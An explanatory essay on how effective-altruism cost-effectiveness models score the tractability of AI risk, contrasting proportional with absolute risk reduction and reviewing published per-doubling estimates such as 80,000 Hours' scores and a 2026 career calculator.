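# Proportional and Absolute Risk Reduction in Models of How Tractable AI Risk Is

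## What does it mean to score tractability as a share of the problem?

The scale, neglectedness and tractability framework is a method for deciding which of the world's problems most deserve extra money or work. Its users estimate three things about a problem: how much good solving all of it would do (scale), how few resources already go to it (neglectedness), and how far extra resources would go towards solving it (tractability). The method developed in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where their donations and careers will help others most. They apply it to problems as different as malaria, factory farming and AI risk, which here means the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a similarly severe catastrophe.

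In the main numerical version of the framework, tractability is the share of a problem that people would expect to solve if the resources going to it doubled. For malaria, this is a share of the total illness and death, while for AI risk it is a share of a probability. Two people who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and 0.1% can therefore agree on every other input and still disagree a hundredfold about the value of the same work. That result depends on an assumption about how the achievable reduction varies with the size of the risk.

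### From criteria in words to a formula

According to *ITN framework*, an encyclopaedia-style entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, Holden Karnofsky first developed the importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN) framework around 2013. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was then building GiveWell Labs, which later became the funder Open Philanthropy and is now called Coefficient Giving. In *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs*, Karnofsky (2013) proposed looking for causes that received unusually little philanthropic funding relative to their importance and tractability.

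A year later, in *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas*, Karnofsky defined the criteria for political causes. Importance was the humanitarian benefit of a small, medium or large policy victory, tractability was the prospect of winning such a victory, and crowdedness was how much existing advocacy already pushed for similar goals. He didn't quantify tractability, but he thought his team could identify unusually tractable causes, where a window of opportunity seemed open, and unusually intractable ones, where a crowded field had reached a stalemate. He put the rest in a middle group. He also saw that the criteria overlapped. Estimating the value of a large victory requires some idea of which victories are possible, and a newcomer has a better chance of changing something in a field with gaps.

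Coefficient Giving still describes its criteria in words. In *Strategic Cause Selection*, it reports that over the last decade it has come to give significantly more weight to importance and somewhat less to tractability, which it found hard to assess over the medium term.

Owen Cotton-Barratt supplied a formula in December 2014, in an essay on research problems of unknown difficulty for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford. In his simplest case, an extra dollar raises the chance of finding a solution this year by k/z, where z is the total spent so far and k is a constant. If having the solution a year earlier is worth B, the extra dollar is worth kB/z. Cotton-Barratt noticed that this product matched the informal criteria, with B as the scale, 1/z as the neglectedness, and k as the tractability. He wrote that it had been fairly easy to see how to measure scale and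 neglectedness, but not at all clear how to put a number on tractability, and the model supplied a way to do so.

His example was nuclear fusion, for which he replaced total spending in the formula with annual spending. He supposed a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, current spending of $5 billion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time the world had spent a hundred times as much as it has so far. The last assumption gives a tractability of about 0.11, so the formula gives $22 of benefit per dollar.

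80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers, published its own version in 2016. At first it scored tractability, which it calls solvability, on a qualitative scale. In February 2017, it announced in *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* that solvability would now mean the percentage of a problem that doubling resources would solve.

### How the units cancel

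What a donor or job-seeker wants to know is the good done by one more unit of resources. In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, the organisation explains that this quantity is hard to estimate in one go, and that it therefore splits it into parts that people can estimate separately. The EA Forum entry writes the parts with their units:

- Scale = good done / % of the problem solved
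- Tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
- Neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra person or dollar

In the product, "% of the problem solved" and "% increase in resources" each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel, leaving good done per extra person or dollar.

Neglectedness in this form is the percentage by which one more person increases the number working on a problem. If a thousand people already work on it, one more is an increase of 0.1%. If ten thousand do, the increase is 0.01%, so neglectedness is ten times lower.

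Expressing tractability as a share is practical because a share has no units, so the same scale works for a disease, a tonnage of carbon dioxide or a probability of extinction. It also lets people judge the size of a problem separately from how easy it is to make progress on it, and 80,000 Hours offers the quantitative version of its framework partly to avoid the double counting that the informal version can produce.

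Some details of the definition matter for AI risk:

- The share is an expected value. A project with a 10% chance of solving the whole problem scores the same as one that is certain to solve a tenth of it.
- The doubling usually covers direct effort only, meaning the work of people who set out to solve the problem. If other people make progress on it for their own reasons, as a company might by making its products more reliable, 80,000 Hours allows for that by lowering the solvability score.
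- Scale and neglectedness have to describe the same problem. An analyst who counts every kind of AI catastrophe under scale, but only technical researchers under neglectedness, will get too favourable an answer.
- 80,000 Hours speaks in one place of a fraction of the problem and in another of a fraction of the *remaining* problem. For a single doubling these are the same. Over three doublings at 10% each, they give 30% and about 27%.

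### The scoring tables

The factors vary so widely between problems that 80,000 Hours scores them on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean a tenfold increase. Adding the scores is therefore equivalent to multiplying the factors. The table below combines the parts of its rubric that are relevant to extinction risk.

| Score | Scale: solving the problem cuts extinction risk by | Neglectedness: full-time staff | Neglectedness: direct annual spending | Solvability: a doubling solves |
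|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | | | |
| 14 | 1% | | | |
| 12 | 0.1% | 1 or fewer | $100,000 or less | |
| 10 | 0.01% | 10 | $1 million | |
| 8 | 0.001% | 100 | $10 million | 100% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 1,000 | $100 million | 10% |
| 4 | 0.00001% | 10,000 | $1 billion | 1% |
| 2 | 0.000001% | 100,000 | $10 billion | 0.1% |
| 0 | 0.0000001% | 1 million | $100 billion | 0.01% |

If staff and spending give different neglectedness scores, 80,000 Hours uses the lower one, because that is where most of the resources are. Its example of a problem with a scale score of 16 is the combined risk of nuclear war and pandemics.

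The full rubric also has columns for economic output and years of healthy life, so users can compare extinction risk with other problems. A scale score of 14, for instance, represents either a 1% cut in extinction risk or a billion years of healthy life saved annually. 80,000 Hours calls these exchange rates extremely uncertain. They matter for ranking AI risk against global health but hardly affect a comparison between two views of AI risk.

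### A worked score of 26

In an illustrative case, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%, a thousand people work full time on reducing it, and doubling that number would remove 1% of the risk. Removing all of the risk would cut extinction risk by 10%, so the scale score is 16. A staff of a thousand gives a neglectedness score of 6. Solving 1% of the problem by doubling the staff gives a solvability score of 4. The three scores add up to 26.

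80,000 Hours gives a short table for converting summed scores back into effects. One extra person reduces existential risk by 0.001% at a total of 28 and by 0.00001% at a total of 24. A total of 26 is a factor of ten from each, at 0.0001%, or one millionth.

The same answer follows without scores. Doubling the workforce by adding 1,000 people removes 1% of a 10% risk, which is 0.1 percentage points, or a probability of 0.001. Each extra person therefore removes an average of 0.001 / 1,000 = 0.000001, or one millionth. With diminishing returns, the first newcomer would remove somewhat more than this average and the last somewhat less. For any total score S, the tables imply that one extra person removes a probability of 10^(S/2 − 19), which is 10^−6 when S = 26.

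80,000 Hours describes such converted figures as "extremely approximate" and prefers to use the scores to compare problems. Even then, it is reasonably confident in a ranking only when two totals differ by at least four points, which is a factor of one hundred, and it treats a difference of three points or fewer as closer to a toss-up.

Suppose a sceptic accepts the thousand staff and the 1% per doubling, but thinks the risk is 0.1%. Scale falls from 16 to 12 and the total from 26 to 22. An extra person then reduces absolute risk by one in a hundred million. Changing this one input, well within the range of published estimates, has moved AI risk's score by four points, the difference that 80,000 Hours takes as grounds for preferring one problem to another. The table's highest row is 10%, but extending it to a pessimist's estimate of 50% gives a scale score of about 17.4.

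### Proportional and absolute reductions

This calculation uses percentages in two ways that are easy to confuse. The 10% in the scale column means ten percentage points of probability, while the 1% in the solvability column means one hundredth of the risk, whatever its size.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, distinguishes relative from absolute risk reduction. A relative, or proportional, reduction by a fraction f takes a risk r to (1 − f)r, so the cut grows in proportion to the baseline. An absolute reduction by f takes it to r − f. A relative reduction of 10% therefore turns an 80% risk into 72%, a 20% risk into 18%, and a 2% risk into 1.8%. An absolute reduction of ten percentage points turns 80% into 70% and 20% into 10%, and is impossible when the risk starts at 2%.

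Mistaking a proportional cut in risk for an absolute one inflates its value by a factor of 1/r, where r is the baseline risk. This factor is modest for people who think the risk is high and very large for people who think it is low. Thorstad discusses a claim by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who supposed that the future could hold 10^16 lives and concluded that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million of them. The multiplication (10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8) works only if the cut is absolute. For a proportional cut of the same size, the result must also be multiplied by r, so at a baseline risk of 10% the hundred million lives would fall to ten million.

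Here r is the baseline risk, the probability of catastrophe if effort stays on its present course, and f is the fraction of that risk that doubling resources removes. Doubling resources lowers the risk from r to (1 − f)r, a reduction of f × r. If r is 10% and f is 0.01, the reduction is 0.1 percentage points. Researchers also express small reductions in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point, so this is a reduction of ten basis points.

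"One per cent of a 10% risk" and "0.1 percentage points" describe the same cut, and anyone who knows r can convert one into the other. The choice between them matters only when r changes, because the analyst then has to decide which number to keep fixed. The following table starts from the worked example and lowers the risk estimate to 1%.

| | r = 10% | r = 1%, same share removed | r = 1%, same percentage points removed |
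|---|---|---|---|
| Risk after a doubling | 9.9% | 0.99% | 0.9% |
| Percentage points removed | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Share of the risk removed | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| Scale + neglectedness + solvability | 16 + 6 + 4 = 26 | 14 + 6 + 4 = 24 | 14 + 6 + 6 = 26 |
| Probability removed by one extra person | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million |

The middle column assumes proportional reduction, where the same effort removes the same fraction of the risk whatever the baseline. The last column assumes absolute reduction, where it removes the same number of percentage points. In that column, the lower risk scores two points lower on scale but two points higher on solvability, so the value of the extra person stays the same.

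Both columns are legitimate uses of the framework, because for any r above zero and any cut, some value of f makes the formula hold. An analyst who revises the scale score but leaves the solvability score unchanged assumes proportional reduction without explicitly deciding to. This is natural with a form that has separate boxes for the two scores.

Scoring tractability as a share of the problem also fits the way 80,000 Hours introduces scale to newcomers. *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, part of its current career guide, says that an intervention's effect is often proportional to the problem's size. A campaign that cuts the energy wasted by idle phone chargers by 10% achieves very little, while one that persuades 10% of people to insulate their homes achieves a lot. A cure for a disease with a million sufferers does a hundred times as much good as a cure for one with ten thousand.

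These comparisons are sound, but they are between two problems that both exist, at their stated sizes, in the same world. When people disagree about AI risk, they give different estimates of a single problem, and at most one estimate can be right. A cure's value grows with the number of patients because it works as well for each additional patient as it did for the last. For the proportional-reduction assumption to hold across estimates of AI risk, safety work would have to behave similarly, removing the same fraction of the danger whether catastrophe is likely or remote.

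## Why would each doubling of resources remove a similar share?

The framework's formula holds however much the share removed varies from one doubling to the next, as finm (2024) points out in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*. Tractability could be 10% for the next doubling and zero for the one after it.

Steady progress is a further assumption, which finm attributes to *Prospecting for Gold*, a 2016 talk by Cotton-Barratt. If tractability stays constant as work accumulates, progress rises with the logarithm of total resources, so each doubling adds the same amount of progress. Economists and effective altruists call this logarithmic returns, and 80,000 Hours thinks it is the most likely form of diminishing returns.

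### A problem of unknown difficulty

The main argument for logarithmic returns comes from *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, where Cotton-Barratt considers one-off problems, such as building an economical fusion reactor, for which nobody knows the resources required even to the nearest power of ten. In his model, using at least a threshold amount of resources, D, solves the problem completely, and using any less achieves nothing. Since nobody knows D, the chance of success with a given amount of resources is the probability that D is no greater than that amount.

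Someone who has no idea of the order of magnitude has little reason to think that a cost of $1–10 million is likelier than one of $10–100 million. Cotton-Barratt approximates this state of mind with a log-uniform distribution, which gives every tenfold step within the plausible range the same probability. If the range runs from x to y, the chance of success by the time total spending reaches z is:

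P(z) = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Doubling the total from z to 2z therefore adds:

P(2z) − P(z) = ln 2 / ln(y/x)

The starting point z has dropped out, so a doubling adds the same probability anywhere in the range. That probability is one divided by the number of doublings between x and y. A range of three orders of magnitude, say from $1 million to $1 billion, contains about ten doublings, so each adds about 10 percentage points. A range of ten orders of magnitude contains about 33, so each adds about 3 percentage points.

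However, each extra dollar adds much less as spending grows. In the range from $1 million to $1 billion, an extra $1 million adds about 1.4 percentage points when spending is $10 million, but only 0.14 when it is $100 million.

The EA Forum post *Against neglectedness* objects that returns needn't diminish on a problem of this kind. If a breakthrough takes a fixed number of hours, someone has to work all of them, so each hour contributes equally. That is true once D is known. Until then, the value of more work depends on the chance that the threshold lies just beyond the current total, and a fixed amount of resources covers less of a logarithmic range as the total grows. Returns therefore diminish because of uncertainty about D, even if the work itself never gets harder.

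As a rough test of whether a problem's difficulty is truly unknown, Cotton-Barratt suggests that no tenfold range of difficulty should hold more than 30% of the probability, though he regards the 30% as adjustable. A log-uniform distribution passes only if it spans at least three and a third orders of magnitude, so a doubling of resources can cover at most about 9% of the probability. The familiar figure of 10% is therefore close to the most that the model allows at the outset for such a problem.

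He also describes cases where the approximation fails. A project may include a predictable component that requires 1,000 units, so no smaller total could succeed. Or a slow but certain method may require 100,000 units, in which case probability is concentrated at that figure.

finm applies the same model to all-or-nothing problems, and gives AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, as one that people often frame in this way. The rest of the world will put in some amount of effort s before a deadline, and the extra effort e matters only if the threshold lies between s and s + e. With a log-uniform range from a to b, the chance of that is ln((s + e)/s) / ln(b/a). The wider the range, the smaller the chance, so people who treat their best guess of the difficulty as certain may greatly overrate a final push.

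In a reply, Cotton-Barratt added that a point estimate can also mislead by making a problem look hopeless when it might turn out to be easy. He also noted that extra research often brings forward a solution the world would have found eventually anyway. The main exception he gave was a problem that must be solved by a particular time. AI risk is such a problem if an alignment method has to exist before the systems that would be dangerous without it.

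### A share of the original or a share of the remainder

The two readings of solvability in the 80,000 Hours framework, as a share of the whole problem or of what remains, diverge over many doublings. If each doubling removes a share f, the part of the problem left after n doublings is:

- 1 − nf, if f is a share of the original problem
- (1 − f)^n, if f is a share of what remains at each step

With f at 10%, the two formulas give the following results.

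| Doublings | Resources, as a multiple of today's | Left, if each removes 10% of the original | Left, if each removes 10% of the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 8 | 70% | 73% |
| 5 | 32 | 50% | 59% |
| 10 | about 1,000 | 0% | 35% |
| 20 | about 1 million | (formula no longer applies) | 12% |

Cotton-Barratt's log-uniform derivation supports the first formula. Each doubling adds the same amount to the total chance of success, as judged from the start, until resources reach the top of the range. The zero after ten doublings follows from the assumption that the solution requires no more than y. Only this first pattern is strictly logarithmic, because under the second the unsolved part falls as a power of total resources.

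The second formula has a separate derivation, which Cotton-Barratt discusses as a model of extreme ignorance. Someone who can't name a plausible range for a problem's difficulty needs a prior (a starting distribution of belief) that favours no particular scale. Updating this prior on the failure of all work so far produces a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of very high difficulties. An extra unit of resources then has a chance α/z of succeeding, where the constant α sets the thickness of the tail. Integrating over a doubling gives a 1 − 2^−α chance of success, however many earlier doublings have failed. An α of about 0.15 gives 10%. Cotton-Barratt credits Fallenstein and Mennen with proposing this distribution for the difficulty of building general-purpose AI. He saw no way to derive α from first principles, and thought people would find it easier to judge the width of a range.

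In the log-uniform model, each doubling removes a constant share of the original risk, so it removes a growing share of the risk that remains after earlier failures. If work worth z has not produced a solution, D must be greater than z, and the chance of success in the next doubling rises to ln 2 / ln(y/z). With ten doublings in the range, this chance starts at 10%, then reaches 20% after five failures and 50% when two doublings are left.

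Few researchers would become this optimistic after a long run of failures, because failure also suggests that the problem may be insoluble. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that the problem can be solved with any amount of work within the range. Each of the ten doublings then adds 1%. After all ten, the first formula leaves 90% of the problem and the second leaves 90.4%, so the choice of formula hardly matters at this rate.

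For AI risk, the problem to be solved is the baseline risk r. After n doublings of resources, the remaining risk is r(1 − nf) if each doubling removes a share f of the original risk, or r(1 − f)^n if each removes a share f of the risk that is left. Both are proportional to r, so choosing between them is separate from choosing between proportional and absolute reduction.

### Fields made up of many problems

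Work on AI risk includes many lines of research and policy, so a single threshold may describe it poorly. In *Theory behind logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt extends the argument to whole fields. He assumes that the difficulty of a field's problems is spread fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are no more valuable on average than easier ones, and that no single discovery dwarfs the rest.

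If researchers solve the easiest problems first, each tenfold range of difficulty contains about the same number of problems and yields about the same total benefit, but takes ten times the resources of the range before it. The field's actual returns, as well as the returns people expect beforehand, are then roughly logarithmic in resources. This also roughly holds if researchers know the value of every problem and pick the best ones first.

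The logarithmic pattern is weaker if researchers know nothing about the problems and work on all of them in parallel. In a simulated field of 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last, the return on an extra unit of effort fell by a factor of only 1.4 as total effort rose from 1,000 to 2,000 units. Logarithmic returns would have halved it. With 200 problems, the return fell by a factor of 1.9.

Cotton-Barratt compares the theory with data in *The law of logarithmic returns*. If resources grow exponentially, logarithmic returns imply steady progress over time. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher reported this pattern for first-rate scientific discoveries in 1978. The number of new drugs approved in the United States has also grown roughly in a straight line while research spending grew exponentially, though Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that the drug figures may have other causes.

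These two cases resemble removing a constant share of the original risk, since each doubling adds the same number of discoveries or drugs. His third example, manufacturing, looks more like removing a constant share of the remaining risk, because each doubling of production tends to cut unit costs by a fixed percentage. He explains this by assuming that each doubling brings the same number of breakthroughs but that their effects multiply, so two improvements that would each halve the cost together cut it to a quarter. Safety measures could plausibly combine in the same way if each one independently halved the risk the others left.

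None of this evidence concerns catastrophic risk, and Cotton-Barratt expects the pattern not to hold at the beginning and end of a field. He cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors with the total number of contributors and found that the first grew with the logarithm of the second in mature fields but with its square root in new ones. Under a square-root law, each doubling achieves about 41% more than the one before, so an estimate of the next doubling's effect in a young field would understate the effects of later doublings.

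### Kwa's hundredfold range

The argument so far concerns successive doublings on a single problem. In *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, Thomas Kwa (2022) uses it to compare problems. He imagines someone who concedes that cause A is 300 times larger than cause B but replies that A might be 100 times less tractable. Kwa thinks this is a much stronger claim than it seems.

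Kwa takes as his reference point a problem with a 10% chance of being solved each time resources double. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for the same 10% chance. Kwa thinks most problems that are solvable in principle are more tractable than this. With a thousandfold increase in effort, he would expect humanity to have far more than a 10% chance of founding a colony on Mars or proving the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics. A problem ten times more tractable than the reference point would be completely solved by the next doubling, and he thinks such opportunities are rare among large and neglected problems. Most candidate problems would therefore have between a 1% and a 100% chance of being solved per doubling. That range spans two orders of magnitude, half as many as the 80,000 Hours scoring table.

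The upper limit is arithmetic, since no one can solve more than all of a problem. The lower limit rests on judgement, though Cotton-Barratt had already given a reason to expect something like it. In his cost-effectiveness model, tractability is p / ln(y/z), where z is current spending and p is the probability of success by the time spending reaches y. The logarithm is 4.6 if y is a hundred times z and 13.8 if y is a million times z, so for the same p, making the problem ten thousand times harder cuts its tractability only threefold.

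Very low tractability usually has to come from a low p, the chance that the work can succeed at all. If success is certain somewhere in the range, the log-uniform model gives 1% per doubling only when the range spans thirty orders of magnitude. A 10% chance of success spread over three orders of magnitude is a much more natural way to get the same figure. Someone who rates the tractability of AI safety at 1% per doubling or below may therefore seriously doubt that any available approach works.

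### Where the hundredfold range fails

Kwa lists several exceptions. Some problems have roughly linear returns. The cost of clearing a heap of rubbish from a back garden, for example, depends on the amount of rubbish, and each lorry-load counts about as much as the last. For these problems, he recommends estimating the share that each extra dollar solves, instead of working with doublings. Other problems may be impossible to solve under the laws of physics. For others still, such as teleportation, researchers wouldn't know where to start even if physics allowed a solution.

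A commenter connected the last exception to AI risk, citing Rob Bensinger's report that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group focused on the danger from advanced AI, saw no promising approach to the core problem. Anyone who shares that view has reason to doubt that AI alignment falls within Kwa's range.

Another commenter described logarithmic returns as essentially a prior for people who don't know a problem's structure. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had yet spent anything on a vaccine for it. But it was obvious that going from $100 billion to $200 billion would make an appreciable difference and that going from $1 million to $2 million would not, because neither of the smaller sums could pay for distributing doses to billions of people. People knew enough about the steps involved to expect little effect below some minimum level of spending, rather than a smooth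 curve. The commenter acknowledged that early spending can still be valuable by attracting later spending.

Readers also disagreed about how much past failure should lower expectations. One argued that a school student who has spent 100 hours on a problem of unknown difficulty probably still has a better than 1% chance of solving it in the next 100. Another replied that the chance could easily be lower if the student had tried every available method and could learn no new ones. AI alignment had already received at least 100,000 hours of research by that reader's rough count, and the answer there depends on whether researchers are still finding new methods to try.

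Another comment was that people define a problem as whatever part of it is left. Fewer than 10% of the world's people are undernourished, yet nobody describes undernourishment as more than 90% solved. Defining a problem this way makes the next piece of progress a larger share of it, so the problem looks more tractable. The estimate of good done per dollar doesn't change, because the redefined problem is smaller in scale by the same factor. But this habit may explain some of the similarity in tractability between problems.

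### One problem and two estimates of it

People who disagree about how hard a problem is should also disagree about the share of it that a doubling removes. *In some cases if a problem is harder humanity should invest*, a post about how 80,000 Hours uses solvability, describes two people assessing the same risk. Person A expects each newcomer to do ten times as much good as person B expects, but also thinks a hundred would be enough. Person B would keep adding people long after that, because each one achieves less and the risk remains. Both can accept diminishing returns and still give different solvability scores for the next doubling.

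Estimates of AI risk partly reflect views about how hard the danger is to prevent, so someone whose baseline is 10% could expect a doubling of resources to remove a smaller share of the risk than someone whose baseline is 0.1%. If the first person expects a doubling to remove 1% of the risk and the second expects it to remove 100%, both fractions are within Kwa's range, and both people expect a reduction of 0.1 percentage points. Logarithmic returns describe how a single problem responds as effort grows, so they don't imply that these two people should use the same fraction.

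## Where do the figures for AI risk removed per doubling come from?

Published figures for the share of AI risk that a doubling of effort would remove range from about 1% to 10%, and all of them are judgements. The most recent source, *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* (2026), is an article with a career calculator. It takes its range of 5–10% from a forum comment and states that nobody has measured the effect.

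### Three estimates in place of one

In 2015, Cotton-Barratt and a co-author built an online tool for estimating the probability that one more person joining the AI safety research community would avert an existential catastrophe. They thought people would find it easier to estimate three other quantities:

- the total existential risk from developing highly capable AI systems, allowing for all the safety work that people will do
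- the size of the safety research community by the time those systems exist
- the percentage of the bad scenarios that doubling this community would avert

If the community has N members, and r and f are as before, an average newcomer in that doubling averts a catastrophe with probability r × f / N. For example, with a risk of 20%, a share of 5% and a community of 5,000, the probability is 0.2 × 0.05 / 5,000, or one in 500,000. Under logarithmic returns, the first newcomer contributes about 1.44 (1 / ln 2) times this average.

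The authors suggested odds of one in 10 billion as a rough threshold for a worthwhile career. Fewer than 10 billion people are alive, and together they may have a large influence over the future, so someone whose career offers much worse odds could probably use their share of that influence better in another way. The example above exceeds the threshold by a factor of 20,000. The authors expected the tool's answers to be accurate only to within a few orders of magnitude.

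One reader complained of now having two confusing questions instead of one: how large the total risk is, and how much a doubling reduces it. The reply was that both questions were still hard, but that it was easier to intuit a plausible range for each. Another reader thought early work would be worth more per person than work near the end, when extra people can't speed up steps that must happen in sequence. The reply was a guess that correcting for this would change the estimate by less than a factor of ten.

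Users enter r and f separately, so the tool, like the 80,000 Hours scoring tables, assumes proportional reduction unless they think to revise both.

### From an average per researcher to a share per doubling

The 2026 calculator credits its per-doubling approach to comments on a 2022 forum post by Jordan Taylor, which estimated the expected impact of an AI safety career under different opinions about AI. For the case where AI would be misaligned by default and safety work could plausibly matter, Taylor assumed that the research community had a 10% chance of averting disaster. Taylor then divided this chance by the expected number of researchers to get the impact of each one.

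A commenter objected that this was an average, and that an additional researcher should contribute less, because a community of 500 would have much more than half the chance of success of a community of 1,000. The commenter suggested spreading the probability of success over doublings of quality-adjusted cumulative effort, so that each doubling within some range removes a fixed percentage of the risk. The commenter thought the results would be similar to Taylor's but a bit smaller if the next doubling were worth a relative reduction of 5–10%.

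At those rates, an average newcomer removes between 0.05/N and 0.10/N of the risk, compared with 0.10/N under Taylor's method. The commenter gave no separate evidence for the range. It is roughly the range in which the two methods agree, and the older method started from Taylor's own guess of 10%.

Taylor responded by adding a correction based on a different curve, in which the contribution of each additional researcher decays exponentially as the community grows. Users set the rate of decay by estimating how halving the community would affect the chance of success. For example, if half the community would have two-thirds of the full community's chance of success, the last researcher contributes about 46% as much as the average researcher.

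Another reader doubted that anyone could write down a realistic curve. Someone might think that a brilliant researcher would never solve the problem alone but that an organisation built around that person might, so returns would increase over part of the range. Someone else might think that no current approach works, so a hundred times as much talent (about seven doublings) would achieve little with the same approaches but might succeed in the right configuration.

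### The 2026 calculator

A first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania made the calculator while choosing between AI safety and earning money to give away. The aim was to find out how much a person would have to donate to GiveWell's recommended charities to do as much good as one early-career safety researcher. The student chose cautious inputs to persuade sceptics.

| Input | Default | Basis |
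|---|---|---|
| Chance of AI catastrophe | 0.75% | A figure wrongly attributed to Samotsvety, a forecasting group |
| Share of the risk removed per doubling | 5% in the article, 7% in a later comment by its author | The 5–10% range from the comment on Taylor's post |
| Effort from one career | 1.7 researcher-years | 3.6 years of work, with a discount for inexperience |
| Effort from the whole field | About 15,000 researcher-years | The author's estimate |
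| Contribution that nobody else would have made | 30% | The author's judgement |
| People at stake | About 90 billion | People alive now, plus future generations discounted for other risks |
| Cost of saving a life by donating | $4,000 | GiveWell's range of $3,000–5,500 |

The career lasts only 3.6 years because the student would graduate in 2029 and assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, arrives around 2033. The discount for inexperience comes from data on Norwegian academics, among whom the less productive half published 15% of the total. A new researcher therefore counts as 0.3 of an average one for two years and 0.7 for the next two.

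Adding 1.7 researcher-years to 15,000 is about 0.000164 of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. At 7% per doubling, this removes 0.0000115 of the risk. Multiplying by the 0.75% baseline and the 30% counterfactual share gives an absolute reduction of about 2.6 in 100 million. With 90 billion people at stake, that is about 2,300 lives, which would cost $9.3 million to save at $4,000 each.

The article's published result is $13.6 million. The steps above give $6.6 million with a share of 5% and reach the published figure only at about 10%, so the spreadsheet presumably includes a value or step that the article leaves out. One of the article's sensitivity tests fits a share of 7% better. With a baseline of 0.38%, the donation needed to match the career falls to $2.5 million a year, and with a share of 3% it falls to $1 million, which is close to what reducing the share from 7% to 3% would give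 (three-sevenths of $2.5 million).

With the default inputs, the matching donation averages $5.1 million a year. This is more than $13.6 million spread over 3.6 years, since the author also discounts donations because AGI may soon end the poverty they relieve if it goes well, or kill the people they saved if it goes badly.

In May 2026, a member of Samotsvety pointed out that the group's actual 2022 estimate was 25%, and that 0.75% was below even its lowest individual forecast. The author, who had used the language model Claude to find sources, couldn't say where the figure had come from. A correction at the top of the article warns that other numbers are probably wrong too, and the author now endorses the exercise only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

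Correcting this input raises the risk by a factor of 33. Because the calculator holds the share of risk removed constant, the matching donation would rise from $5.1 million to roughly $170 million a year. If it instead held the number of percentage points removed constant, the correction would change the result very little.

The article also mixes proportional and absolute reduction. Its author writes that the whole field might reduce the risk by 0.03 to 3 percentage points, depending on the share removed per doubling. The upper figure is impossible with a baseline risk of 0.75%. If each doubling removes 5% of that risk, the first lowers it by about 0.04 percentage points.

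Several readers worried more about the sign of the effect than its size. One argued that much past safety research had sped up AI development by making AI easier to commercialise. The author suggested accounting for this by giving each doubling a 90% chance of lowering the risk by 10% and a 10% chance of raising it by 10%, for an expected reduction of 8%. The reader thought people should first work out why earlier work had caused harm and how to avoid repeating it, which adjusting the inputs would not show.

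### Models that avoid a per-doubling figure

*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* instead measures a career's effect in "microdooms", each an absolute reduction of one in a million in the probability of catastrophe. With 8 billion people alive, averting one microdoom is equivalent to saving about 8,000 present lives, or $40 million at $5,000 per life. By the calculation above, the student's career would avert about 0.026 microdooms. The unit makes the size of a reduction clear but doesn't show how to estimate it.

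*The impact you might have working on AI safety* combines a user's beliefs about when AGI will arrive, how it would go by default, and when researchers will work out how to align it. The user also estimates how much their organisation contributes to alignment and how much they help the organisation. Their impact is the difference between the chance of doom with and without their help. The model calculates the effect of extra work, but the result depends on beliefs about alignment timelines that are no easier to check than a figure for the percentage of risk removed per doubling.

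### The 80,000 Hours solvability score

In a profile of AI risk from about 2017, Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours estimated that doubling effort on the problem would reduce the risk by around 1%, and so gave it a solvability score of 4 out of 8. He scored its scale at 15, based on a 1–10% chance of a serious catastrophe within a century, and its neglectedness at 8, based on annual funding of $10 million, for a total of 27.

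These inputs imply that another $10 million a year would have reduced the risk by between 0.01 and 0.1 percentage points, or 1 to 10 basis points. The tenfold spread comes entirely from the baseline risk, because the 1% proportional reduction is the same at both ends of the range.

Wiblin based the profile on conversations with researchers and a donor, but he didn't derive the 1% from any data. He wrote that it was unknown how fast progress could be. He expected early work to progress quickly because the easiest discoveries were still available, but he acknowledged that someone could believe in the danger and still be pessimistic about research.

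80,000 Hours writes in its current problem profile, *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, that it is optimistic the problem is tractable, and it points to the many available approaches. It adds that, given the stakes, many more people might reasonably work on the problem even if the chance of success is low. That argument holds for a wide range of values of f, so it can't help in choosing between 1% and 10%.

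The figures also refer to doublings of different things:

| Estimate | Share of the risk removed | What doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 tool | The user's own estimate | The eventual size of the research community |
| Wiblin, about 2017 | About 1% | Effort, starting from annual funding of $10 million |
| Comment on Taylor's post, 2022 | 5–10% | Cumulative effort, adjusted for quality |
| 2026 calculator | 5% or 7% | Cumulative research effort or, in its author's later comment, staff |

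Doubling the staff is not the same as doubling cumulative effort. At the calculator's figure of about 1,100 people, the field would take nearly 14 years to add another 15,000 researcher-years. Doubling the staff immediately would shorten this to about seven years, which is too long if AGI arrives in 2033. Staff and cumulative effort double at the same pace only when a field has been growing at a steady exponential rate for a long time.

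### What surveys have asked

Expert surveys usually collect estimates of the risk itself. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* reports a 2021 survey that came closer to measuring the effect of more work. The organiser sent it to the research team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and people who had recently left OpenAI, among others. It asked about existential risk from doing too little technical safety research and, separately, about existential risk from misaligned AI. The organiser expected respondents to give a lower answer to the first question than to the second if they thought misalignment would remain a serious danger even after a vast research effort, such as one using thousands of emulated human brains.

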